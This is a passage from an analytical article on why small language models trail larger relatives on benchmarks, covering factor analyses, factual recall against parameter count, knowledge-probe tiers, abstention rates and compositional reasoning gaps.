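The gpt-oss models are better evidence for the one-gap account. Lowering the log-odds of the larger model's score on each test by 0.45, a value chosen to fit the middle of the range, gives a prediction for the smaller model.

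| Test | Predicted score for the 20b | Actual score | Actual shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 51.4 | 60.7 | 0.07 |
| AIME 2025, no tools | 88.7 | 91.7 | 0.11 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10.0 | 10.9 | 0.36 |
| Aider Polyglot | 33.7 | 34.2 | 0.43 |
| MMLU | 85.2 | 85.3 | 0.44 |
| Tau-Bench Airline | 38.2 | 38.0 | 0.46 |
| GPQA Diamond | 72.0 | 71.5 | 0.47 |
| Tau-Bench Retail | 57.3 | 54.8 | 0.55 |
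| PersonQA | 21.3 | 15.5 | 0.84 |
| SimpleQA | 11.4 | 6.7 | 1.03 |

Six tests, from Humanity's Last Exam to Tau-Bench Retail, come out within three points. That is a success for such a crude idea, because the tests' relative losses range from 5% to 27% and they test skills that have little in common. The table leaves out HealthBench because its scores add up points on a rubric, so dividing the share correct by the share wrong has no clear meaning.

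The predictions are off at the two ends, where the smaller model does much worse than predicted on both recall tests and 9 points better than predicted on SWE-bench. The AIME result could easily be chance, since its standard error is almost 1. But SimpleQA has about 4,000 questions and SWE-bench about 500, so their standard errors are near 0.08 and 0.13. The difference between their shifts is about six times what those errors would lead one to expect, so a single gap measured on equally steep tests can't produce both shifts.

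At low reasoning effort, the shifts on SWE-bench and AIME are typical, at 0.43 and 0.54. So the smaller model catches up on bug-fixing and mathematics because it writes more before answering, not because it is inherently strong at them.

### Steeper tests

The one-gap account could still explain why the shift differs between tests. The shift is *a* times the gap in ability, and *a* can vary from test to test. The same gap produces a larger shift on a steeper test, where *a* is larger.

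Steepness varies from question to question. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fits the formula to eight safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as a correct answer. Within every benchmark, steepness, or discrimination, varied about tenfold from prompt to prompt, and statistical tests rejected a common value on all eight. Exams and programming tests may well vary less, but it would be odd if they didn't vary at all.

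A whole benchmark can also have a flatter slope than its individual questions. Ho and colleagues treat a benchmark's slope as a measure of how widely its tasks spread in difficulty. Suppose the two models in the table, with abilities 2 and 1, took a test where half the questions had a difficulty of −2 and half a difficulty of 6. They would score 50.0% and 48.0%, a shift of only 0.08, even though the gap in ability is still 1. This kind of spread probably doesn't explain the tie on SWE-bench, because it would require few bugs between those that both gpt-oss models can fix and those that neither can. The smaller model's score rises from 37% to 61% as its reasoning effort goes from low to high, so plenty of the bugs are in between.

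If each test has a fixed slope, the shifts on two tests should have the same ratio for every pair of models, but in Gemma 4 the ratio varies widely. From the 31B to the E2B, the shift is 2.6 on AIME and 2.9 on Terminal Bench Hard, a ratio of about 0.9. From the 31B to the 26B-A4B, the shifts are 0.09 and 1.24, a ratio of about 0.07. Even allowing for the noise in a test of 30 problems like AIME, that difference is hard to reconcile with a single ability.

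If a single ability determined how well each model did, the abler model would have the better chance on every question, whatever the slopes, as Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*. The 12B and the 26B-A4B don't fit this pattern, since the 12B leads by 11 points on Tau2 telecom but trails by 5 on MMLU-Pro. Luo and colleagues found many such reversals among 1,348 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of short reasoning puzzles. Two 70-billion-parameter models, both built on Llama 3, differed by only seven correct answers out of 5,761, but one was better at putting adjectives in the right order and the other at logical deduction.

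Some reversals don't reflect a skill, though. Two 7-billion-parameter models in the same data had almost equal totals on a set of questions about humorous misspellings of names. One did about 30 points better when the correct answer was A, and the other did about 35 points better when it was C. Such differences make a model look uneven when it may just tend to choose one letter.

### How much one factor explains

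With hundreds of models, researchers can ask how many separate abilities are needed to explain the scores. They put the scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and look for a few underlying quantities that reproduce most of the table. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then the one that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. Factor analysis is similar but sets aside variation specific to a single test, which is why Maimon and colleagues (2025) prefer it in *From Benchmarks to Skills*.

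*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), the most cited of the older results, analysed the scores of 77 models without chat training on a handful of standard tests. The first principal component was close to an average of all the scores and captured nearly 80% of the variation. Two more components, one weighted towards mathematics and code and the other mainly towards programming, brought the total to about 97%. Within each model family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training computation. This fits the one-gap account because it places a small model and its larger relative on the same line.

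Newer models and harder tests give similar figures. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed 96 model configurations on a July 2026 leaderboard of twelve benchmarks, including professional work and command-line tasks. The first component captured 79.4% of the variance, and the standard rule for counting factors kept only one. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, again with one factor.

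The first component explains less of the variation when the tests are more varied. It captured only about half in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a late 2025 analysis by the research group Epoch AI. The tests included games, vision and operating a computer, and many missing scores had to be estimated. The second component was borderline significant. It favoured models that were good at acting as agents but poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models.

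Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on every task, and a developer can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, which rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Both worlds produce a large first component, and the Claude pattern is weak evidence for the contingent one. The difference matters for small models because, in a contingent world, a developer could devote a model's limited parameters to some skills and skip others.

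The 80% share describes differences across a whole sample, so it also depends on which models are included. A sample that runs from very weak models to very strong ones will have a large first component almost by construction. A 31-billion-parameter model and a 26-billion-parameter model from the same family are close together on that component, so the remaining 20% can easily decide which of them scores higher on a given test.

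Zhu checked whether the leftover variation matters by hiding one of the four professional and agent benchmarks at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the others explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. When Zhu switched from linear methods to decision trees, which fitted the data less well, the plain average did better than the three factors. The scores probably have more than one dimension, but the extra ones don't add much to the average prediction.

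### Is there a factor for size or for knowledge?

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the general factor is mostly a proxy for parameter count. Across 4,395 models and 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks share, and a curve based on parameter count explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Removing the effect of size from every score lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

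These numbers support a weaker claim than Kearns makes. About half of the general factor is unrelated to size, and most of the correlation remains after the adjustment. Kearns also reports that the dominant factor split into three, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation, in a model that included parameter count. But once Kearns had converted the scores to log-odds, the factor split in almost the same way without parameter count. When Zhu made a similar conversion, the first factor's share rose to 92%. Shares like these depend heavily on the analyst's choices, so it would be unwise to rely much on any one of them.

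The three factors rise at different model sizes. The first to rise covers counting objects, reading simple tables and recommending a film similar to others on a list. The second covers sarcasm, everyday causes and some deduction. The third, which is mostly present in the largest models, covers tasks such as tracking a set of objects through a series of swaps. If this pattern holds up, a small model would lose the most on tasks that require tracking something over several steps, even after allowing for difficulty.

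The evidence for a separate knowledge factor is patchy. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and Hao, 2023) found three factors in 29 models. The factor that included questions about facts had the strongest correlation with the logarithm of parameter count, 0.70, but it also included summarizing and several kinds of reasoning. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found a general factor in 591 models and a second factor that mixed knowledge with reading and writing. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) fitted three factors to 858 questions from six benchmarks. These factors corresponded to arithmetic, everyday common sense and resistance to popular misconceptions, and none corresponded to knowledge. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports hints of a split between "breadth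 of recall" and "depth of search" after reasoning models arrived, but this evidence comes from four models.

Factor analysis can only find what several tests in a set have in common, and these sets contain hardly any tests of closed-book recall of obscure facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested that ability directly. Across 93 open models, the logarithm of parameter count explained 91% of the variation in accuracy, and newer models were not measurably better than older ones of the same size. In Zhu's data, by contrast, release date alone explains about half of the variation in the general factor. If one ability were behind both fact recall and the general factor, small models should have improved at recalling facts as they improved at mathematics.

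The one-gap account should therefore be the starting assumption. It explains why a small model can do fine on IFEval and poorly on IFBench, and it closely predicts six of the ten gpt-oss scores. Rare facts are the clearest exception, because the small model is further behind on them than its other results suggest, and better training hasn't closed that gap.

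## Why factual recall falls early

The usual explanation for small models' poor factual recall starts from the difference between applying a procedure and remembering a fact. A person who has learned long multiplication can multiply any two numbers, even pairs they have never seen, but no such procedure gives the year the town of Eliot, Maine was founded. A person has to remember that it was 1810, and so does a language model with no documents or search to consult.

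### Bits per fact and bits per parameter

A model can use general knowledge to narrow down an institution's founding year a little, since few surviving institutions were founded before about 1500, but that still leaves about 500 candidates. Picking one takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, where a bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. Li, whose probe study found the close link between recall and parameter count, calls such facts incompressible. Better reasoning can't supply those 9 bits, so the model has to store them in its parameters.

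A language model's parameters can store only a limited amount of information. Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) measured this limit in *Physics of Language Models* using facts about invented people. They gave each person a random name, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and a place of work determined by the employer. Excluding the name, these random choices contain about 48 bits of information per person. They turned the facts into short biographies and trained models from scratch on these alone until each fact had appeared 1,000 times, mostly in different wordings. They then calculated the minimum number of bits a trained model must store to predict the facts as accurately as it did, and divided that by its number of parameters. The result stayed close to 2 bits per parameter across models of many depths and widths.

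Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained GPT-style models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and measured how much of the strings the models retained. Memorizing random strings is a different task from learning facts about named people, so the two estimates don't contradict each other.

The table applies the lower estimate to a model with 4 billion parameters and one with 30 billion. It assumes that each fact takes 50 bits, including the value and its link to the right person or place. The last row also assumes that grammar, reasoning and other skills take up 2 billion parameters in each model. The 2 billion figure is invented, but some parameters must go to these skills, because a model couldn't process a question using stored facts alone.

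| | 4 billion | 30 billion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity at 2 bits per parameter | 8 billion bits | 60 billion bits | 7.5 |
| Facts, if all parameters store facts | 160 million | 1.2 billion | 7.5 |
| Facts, if skills use 2 billion parameters | 80 million | 1.12 billion | 14 |

If skills need roughly the same number of parameters in a small model as in a large one, they leave a smaller share of the small model's parameters for facts. The number of facts it can store then falls by a larger factor than its size.

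### Why rare facts go first

Training adjusts a model to predict its training text, so each repetition of a fact reinforces it. Some facts appear on the web millions of times and others hardly ever. Under Zipf's law, a common approximation, the *r*-th most popular fact gets mentions in proportion to 1/*r*, so the thousandth most popular fact would get a thousandth as many mentions as the most popular one.

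Suppose the web contains 10 billion facts that follow this law, and each of the two models in the table stores the most popular facts first until it is full. By the figures in the middle row, the small model stores 1.6% of the facts and the large one 12%. Because these are the most popular facts, they account for 82% and 91% of all mentions. If a test asked about facts in proportion to how often people mention them, the small model would score 9 points lower than the large one. If the test covered only facts ranked between 160 million and 1.2 billion, the large model would score 100% and the small one zero. Real models don't have such a sharp cutoff, but the example shows how two tests of "knowledge" can give such different results for the same pair of models.

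Under the same assumptions, every tenfold cut in capacity lowers the score on the popular test by about 10 points, so a plot of the score against the logarithm of model size would be a straight line.

Recall depends on the popularity of the particular fact, and a famous subject can have obscure facts. Li compared how often models could name an entity with how often they knew its founding or opening year. For entities with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, the models got 73% of the names and 47% of the years. For entities with articles in at most five, they got 30% of the names and 26% of the years. A famous bridge's name appears whenever someone writes about the bridge, but few writers mention the year it opened. Similarly, models recognized computer scientists who had their own Wikipedia page or were associated with a very widely used tool at least 86% of the time,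 regardless of how often other researchers had cited them.

### Are small models actually full?

Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate casts doubt on the storage argument. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. The smaller gpt-oss model has three times as many parameters and gets 6.7% on SimpleQA. If the estimate holds for this model, it can store 42 billion bits, and lack of space seems an unlikely explanation for its score.

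Other estimates of how much a model can memorize are much lower. In a 2024 paper cited by Li, Lu and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorize all the facts in Wikidata, a public database.

Much of the difficulty goes away when training conditions are closer to those of a real model. Allen-Zhu and Li measured 2 bits per parameter for facts that a model sees 1,000 times, but only 1 bit for facts it sees 100 times. They also mixed the biographies with useless text, at seven useless tokens for every useful one. This reduced the capacity for useful facts by another factor of 20 at 100 exposures, but only by a factor of 1.3 at 1,000 exposures. If those numbers carried over to the 4-billion-parameter model in the example, it would store about 4 million rare facts, seen 100 times each, instead of 160 million, though it would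 still keep most of the common ones.

The researchers recovered most of this loss by putting a special marker at the start of each useful passage in the training text, much as a web page might begin with the name of its site. The reduction shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The model evidently had capacity that ordinary training hadn't used. A small model can therefore miss rare facts well before it reaches its theoretical limit.

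For a fixed amount of training computation, a developer can choose between a larger model and more text. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts and colleagues (2025) found that knowledge questions did best with relatively more parameters, and code with relatively more data. The difference remained when they varied the proportions of each kind of text in the training mix. This suggests that too few exposures are not the whole problem, since one would expect more text to be the best remedy if they were. Size seems to matter even for facts that would fit in a smaller model, perhaps because larger models learn more from each exposure. Li cites work by Chang and colleagues (2024) in which models with 7 billion parameters acquired facts more effectively than models with 1 billion.

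### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

A model can use the same procedure to find an answer in any passage it is given. If the storage argument is right, shrinking the model should therefore harm this ability less than it harms recall. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* on what are now old models, mainly four from Meta's OPT and LLaMA families with 13 to 33 billion parameters. They set a growing share of the weights to zero, without retraining, to find the share at which average accuracy had fallen by 5% of its original value.

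| What the model had to do | Share of weights removed at a 5% loss |
|---|---|
| Answer trivia questions from memory | 30% |
| Answer questions from another set, WebQuestions, from memory | 40% |
| Answer trivia questions with a supporting passage | 50% |
| Answer questions from Google searches with a supporting passage | 60% |
| Give the made-up answer in a passage that contradicts the real one | 70% |
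| Infer a rule from 32 numerical examples | 60% to 70% |

The questions with made-up answers are the most informative, because a model that relies on its memory gets them wrong. A pruned version of OPT-30B even did 9.7% better on them than the original model.

Pruning might damage recall for reasons other than reduced size, so Jin and colleagues also compared OPT models of different sizes that Meta had trained separately on the same amount of text. The recall score was more than 5% lower for the model with 13 billion parameters than for the one with 30 billion. When the models were given a supporting passage, even the one with 6.7 billion parameters scored within 5% of the one with 30 billion.

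Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token by itself. In LLaMA-13B, removing 60% of the feed-forward weights reduced trivia accuracy 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights. For inferring rules, the two parts mattered about equally. The trivia result agrees with other research that locates stored facts mainly in the feed-forward weights.

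The exact percentages are somewhat doubtful because two of the three rule-finding tests had only two possible answers, and the researchers didn't correct for guessing. On such a test, a fall from 80% to 76% counts as a 5% loss, but it is 13% of the performance above chance. The models were also lightly trained by current standards. OPT-30B was trained on at most about 10 tokens of text per parameter, while the smallest of Ai2's Olmicro models was trained on about 1,500. A heavily trained model probably has fewer unneeded weights.

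The ordering is more reliable, since Collado-Montañez and colleagues found a similar one in 23 newer models. But it applies to looking things up in a prompt, not to every task that uses one. The smallest Gemma 4 model retrieves items from a long prompt well but fails almost completely on GraphWalks.

### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, first published in April 2026, extends the evidence to current models and a far wider range of sizes. It has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy ones, and the hard ones come from the Wikidata database and from records of computer scientists. Li sorted the questions by testing six models of increasing ability on every one, from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs in the fourth tier, for example, if a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model misses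 it and a 235-billion-parameter one answers it correctly. The seventh tier contains the questions that all six missed.

The table gives the percentage correct for two pairs of relatives.

| Tier | Example | gpt-oss 120b | gpt-oss 20b | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The capital of Norway | 97 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| 2 | The composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 98 | 95 | 98 | 79 |
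| 3 | The year of the Battle of Hastings | 85 | 64 | 64 | 26 |
| 4 | The research field of Peter Druschel, a computer scientist | 63 | 26 | 36 | 7 |
| 5 | The founding year of Eliot, Maine | 31 | 7 | 15 | 6 |
| 6 | The founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 12 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 7 | The country in which Tadekho Hill lies | 9 | 6 | 8 | 13 |

Both small models correctly name the capital of Norway. Losses begin in the second tier for the Gemma model with 4 billion parameters and in the third for gpt-oss 20b. Most correct answers in the last two tiers are probably lucky guesses, since even the Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters gets 12% in the seventh tier. Those two tiers are therefore nearly useless for comparing models of this size.

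In log-odds, gpt-oss 20b trails the 120b by 1.2 in the third tier, 1.6 in the fourth and 1.8 in the fifth. Its usual gap on other kinds of test is about 0.45. Some of the excess arises because Li put a question in the fourth tier only if a larger Qwen model beat a smaller one on it. SimpleQA's questions weren't sorted by model size, so its gap of 1.03 is a fairer figure, and it is still more than twice the usual gap.

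#### The link with size

Li used 93 open models for calibration, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Their average score over the tiers falls by 15.9 points for each tenfold cut in size. The line fitted to these scores explains 91% of their variation (R-squared = 0.91).

Much of the slope comes from the sorting into tiers. By design, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answers one tier out of seven, and the trillion-parameter model that marks the end of the fifth tier answers five. The difference is 57 points over 3.3 tenfold steps, or about 17 points per step, before anyone tests another model. The close fit is still a real finding, because the other 88 models didn't have to fall near the line. Li also cites Kandpal and colleagues (2023), who found an almost perfectly straight line for rare facts within a single model family, BLOOM.

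A model's score gives only a rough estimate of its size. The 90% interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction, so a score typical of 10 billion parameters is compatible with about 3 to 32 billion. Some models fall well outside that range, and a well-trained small model can recall more facts than a badly trained one several times its size. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters but scores like a model with 1.5 trillion, while Tencent's Hunyuan A13B has 80 billion and scores like one with 4 to 6 billion.

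Li's filtering choices also affect the fit:

- Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller model in the sorting set had answered correctly where a larger one had failed. This removes ambiguous questions, but it also removes evidence against a link with size.
- The calibration leaves out models that refuse unusually often and models whose later training seems to have damaged their recall. In a separate analysis of 100 models, size alone explained 81% of the variation.
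- The revised version excludes 89 questions with ambiguous names or wrong answers, which raised the R-squared from 0.90 to 0.91.

Li revised the paper in response to a critique by Benjamin and Lawrence, who reran the first version's code for a post on the forum LessWrong. They flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or incorrect, including a quarter of the questions about researchers, many of whom share a name with someone else in the field. They also found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it didn't. The first version deducted a point for each wrong answer, so this error raised the scores of small models, which guess a lot. Correcting both faults cut the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion, and Li's revised estimate is 4.7 trillion. Such estimates are unreliable, but the link between recall and size held up in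 every check Benjamin and Lawrence made, with an R-squared between 0.78 and 0.92 depending on the choices made.

#### Total or active parameters

For the 41 mixture-of-experts models in the calibration, total parameters explain 67% of the variation in scores, while active parameters explain 41%. Benjamin and Lawrence think this gap is partly an artefact, because most of the models have a similar number of active parameters, between 10 and 40 billion. They still agree that total parameters matter more, because they found that a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion total parameters recalls facts like a dense model of that size.

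The two gpt-oss models differ 5.6-fold in total parameters but only 1.4-fold in active ones, so their scores can be used to check which count better predicts factual recall. At 15.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters, the gap should be 12 points based on total parameters and 2 points based on active ones. The actual gap is 13 points (56.4% versus 43.5%).

Allen-Zhu and Li's controlled experiments support the same conclusion. They compared a mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts to a dense model of the same total size. The dense model stored only 1.3 times as many facts, although the mixture-of-experts model used 8.8% of its parameters on any one token. A mixture-of-experts model such as Gemma 4's 26B-A4B should therefore do far better on recall than its 4 billion active parameters suggest. It scores 45.2% on Li's probes, against 47.0% for the dense 31B.

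### The Densing Law and its limits

Small models have improved very quickly at most tasks other than factual recall. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) measured this improvement in *Densing Law of LLMs*. They trained reference models with 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters and used them to estimate how large a reference model would have to be to match another model's scores. They divided this effective size by the model's actual size to get its capability density. Llama-1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. By 2024, Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B had reached about 3.

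Xiao and colleagues found that the highest density achieved so far among 29 open models doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, a MiniCPM model with 2.4 billion parameters matched Mistral-7B about four months after Mistral-7B's release. Li gives the doubling time as 3.5 months, citing a later version of the paper. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the growth to more and better training data.

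Xiao and colleagues base their estimate on five tests: two of programming, one of mathematics, one of logical puzzles, and MMLU, the only one that depends heavily on knowledge. They note that other benchmarks might give a somewhat different rate; for obscure facts, the rate is very different.

Li fitted the probe scores of 100 open models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, to this formula:

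score = b₀ + b₁ · log₁₀(parameters) + b₂ · (release date in months)

If knowledge per parameter doubled every 3.5 months, b₂ would be 1.29 points a month, but the estimate is 0.13, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Li ran similar regressions on developers' published scores for smaller sets of models. At a fixed size, scores rose by 2.0 points a month on GPQA Diamond, 0.8 on MMLU-Pro and only 0.03 on SimpleQA. The SimpleQA figure is based on ten models.

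Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 27B scores 46.5% on Li's probes, and Gemma 4 31B, which is slightly larger and a generation newer, scores 47.0%. But on the AIME 2026 mathematics problems, with written reasoning, the older model scores 20.8% and the newer one 89.2%.

Li says the result falsifies the Densing Law. Benjamin and Lawrence object that the law was never meant to cover the recall of rare facts, so the result only shows a limit to it. Li also tracks the average across models, whereas Xiao and colleagues track the best model at each date. Benjamin and Lawrence do agree with Li's narrower claim that the monthly trend is close to zero. They added controls for developer and model family, removed the models Li had used for sorting, and changed the scoring, and the trend stayed within 0.4 points of zero each time.

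Factual recall at a given model size may still be improving slowly. A gain of 0.13 points a month is like adding 28% more parameters a year, and the top of the interval is like almost doubling them. The Densing Law's rate would be like multiplying them by eleven each year. A small model released in 2026 may recall slightly more facts than one of the same size from 2024, but it is still far behind the large models of 2024, though it may well have caught up with them in mathematics.

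### Not knowing and not abstaining

A model that doesn't know an answer can guess or decline, and small models differ widely in which they do. The share of questions a model gets wrong is the product of two quantities:

share wrong = (1 − share right) × guessing rate

Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the guessing rate is the share it answers wrong instead of leaving unanswered. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss 120b answers 78% of the questions wrong and gpt-oss 20b answers 91% wrong. Their guessing rates are 94% and 98%. If the 20b had guessed at the same rate as the 120b, it would have answered 88% of the questions wrong. So about 9.5 of the 13 extra points come from the 20b answering fewer questions correctly, and the rest come from its higher guessing rate.

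In other families, the smaller model gives fewer wrong answers than the larger one. The next table shows results on Li's sixth tier for models released in 2025. The models declined to answer most of the questions missing from the first two columns.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47% | 52% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 25% | 74% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 8% | 73% | 79% |
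| GPT-5 | 44% | 26% | 46% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7% | 3% | 3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| gpt-oss 120b | 12% | 60% | 68% |
| gpt-oss 20b | 6% | 82% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 29% | 16% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 12% | 12% |

In all four families, smaller models get a smaller share of answers right. The share of wrong answers rises as models shrink in two families and falls in the other two. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini both come from OpenAI, but one gets 74% of these questions wrong and the other 3%, so how often a model guesses must depend mostly on how its developer trained it to handle uncertainty.

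A low share of wrong answers doesn't mean that a model can recall many facts, because it may be declining to answer most questions. GPT-5 mini declines about nine in ten of these questions. The full GPT-5 answers six times as many correctly but gets a quarter of all the questions wrong, so GPT-5 mini is safer for someone who can look up whatever it declines to answer.

Refusals can also lower a model's score even when it has stored the facts, because Li's score treats a refusal like a wrong answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72.6% on the probes, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scores 51.1%. In the fifth tier, the older model refuses 15% of the questions and the newer one refuses 85%. On Li's line, a fall of 21.5 points would correspond to a model more than twenty times smaller. Sonnet 4 may still store many of the facts it won't state, but we can't tell from the scores.

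Some of the shortfall in GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 could likewise come from declining to answer, but this doesn't explain the gap between the gpt-oss models. In the sixth tier, the 20b model declines about 12% of the questions and the 120b model about 28%, so the smaller model answers more of them but gets only half as many right.

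## Why problems with many dependent steps fall further

In many tasks, each step uses the result of the one before, so a single mistake can spoil every later step. A small model that makes slightly more mistakes per step than a larger model from the same family may complete far fewer of these tasks. It may also struggle to combine steps that it can perform one at a time. Researchers can distinguish these two causes by chaining together problems that the model already solves well.

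### Two word problems in a chain

*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) introduces Compositional GSM, a test made of 1,200 pairs of grade-school math problems from GSM8K. The answer to the first problem in each pair is a number, X, in the second. In the first problem of one pair, 27 unicorns are left in the world, a third of them live in the Scottish Highlands, and two thirds of those are female, so X, the number of female Scottish unicorns, is 6. In the second, Peter's locker measures X cubic inches, which is a quarter of the size of Zack's, and Zack's is half the size of Timothy's. The model has to work out that Timothy's locker measures 48 cubic inches.

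Suppose a model solves a share S₁ of the first problems and S₂ of the second problems when each stands alone. If chaining adds no difficulty, it should solve S₁ × S₂ of the pairs. The compositional gap is the difference between its actual score and this prediction:

gap = combined score − S₁ × S₂

With S₁ = S₂ = 0.9, the prediction is 0.81. A model that solves 81% of the pairs has a gap of zero, and one that solves 60% has a gap of −0.21.

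Multiplying the two scores already widens the difference in points between models. If one model solves 95% of single problems and another solves 90%, their predicted scores on pairs are 90% and 81%, so a 5-point drop becomes a 9-point one. In log-odds the drop hardly changes, from 0.75 to 0.78. A pair of problems is therefore a harder test, and a single gap in ability explains the larger drop in points, but a negative compositional gap needs another explanation.

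Most of the models in the study had a negative gap, and the gap was larger in small and cheap models. Hosseini and colleagues compared a cheaper and a more expensive model in each of four families. The cheaper models scored about the same or slightly lower on GSM8K, but their gaps were 2 to 12 times as large. Extra training in mathematics didn't help much. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved over 80% of the competition problems in MATH but fewer than 60% of the paired grade-school problems. The 72-billion-parameter version scored nearly the same on GSM8K but did far better on the pairs.

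In the smaller models of the Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, raised GSM8K scores far more than combined scores. This pattern was mostly absent or reversed in the larger models, though developers had used similar training for both sizes. The researchers also trained Gemma 2 27B on GSM8K solutions. Both scores rose for the first 100 training steps, but by step 400 the combined score had fallen while the GSM8K score had kept rising.

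Hosseini and colleagues consider it unlikely that GSM8K's questions had leaked into the training data and that the models had memorized the answers. The second problem in each pair is a GSM8K problem with one number changed, so a memorized answer would be wrong, yet most models did about as well on the changed problems as on the originals. The models may still have been trained heavily on problems of the same type, as the results of instruction tuning suggest.

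Some models failed the first problem more often when a second one followed it, usually because they overlooked a detail such as the word "each". Models also failed the second problem more often than usual, even after solving the first correctly. Having both problems in the prompt did little harm when the second didn't need the first one's answer, so most of the difficulty came from the dependence between them. Smaller models gained more than larger ones from writing their solutions as code.

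### Two facts in a row

The models in that study could write out their working. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, tested two-step questions that a model had to answer immediately. For example, to give the birth year of the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, a model needs to know that John Boyne wrote it and that Boyne was born in 1971. Unlike Hosseini and colleagues, they define the gap as the share of combined questions a model gets wrong when it gets both steps right separately.

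In the Llama 3 family, this gap falls from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion. In OLMo 2, it falls from 74% at 1 billion to 49% at 32 billion. The improvement slows with size, and there is none between Llama 3's 70-billion and 405-billion models. These averages are rough because they cover only four tasks with 100 examples each, but a 39% failure rate is still high for one of the largest open models. Press and colleagues (2023) found earlier that the gap didn't shrink with size in the GPT-3 family.

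Khandelwal and Pavlick also looked at the activations in a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. On some tasks, such as translating a word's opposite into Spanish, the intermediate result was visible in the middle layers before the answer appeared. On others, such as giving the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director's name, even when the answer was right. The model seems to have linked some films directly to a year. Whether an intermediate result was visible was only weakly related to accuracy, so failing to form one doesn't explain most of the errors.

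Written reasoning narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The gap was 41% for DeepSeek-V3 and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, the version that reasons in writing. It was 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of about the same generation.

### Several problems in one prompt

In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) tested models on problems that did not depend on each other. They selected questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three, then put between 3 and 20 of them into one prompt. The models missed more of these questions than their error rates in isolation predicted. Claude Opus 5, a much larger model than the others in the study, lost about 7 points on GPQA Diamond when the prompt contained ten questions.

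The researchers attribute the loss to shorter reasoning. With *k* questions in the prompt, the reasoning on each one shrank to roughly *k*^−0.54 of its usual length in the median case, which is about 38% with six questions and 29% with ten. Every question lost a similar share of its reasoning, so the loss was greatest on questions that needed long reasoning.

The table shows accuracy on all of GPQA Diamond, including questions the models couldn't reliably answer alone.

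| Model | One question per prompt | Six questions per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, distilled from R1 | 49.1% | 23.6% |
| Llama 8B, distilled from R1 | 47.7% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, distilled from R1 | 60.8% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.7% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 61.5% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 83.2% | 79.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.5% | 88.7% |

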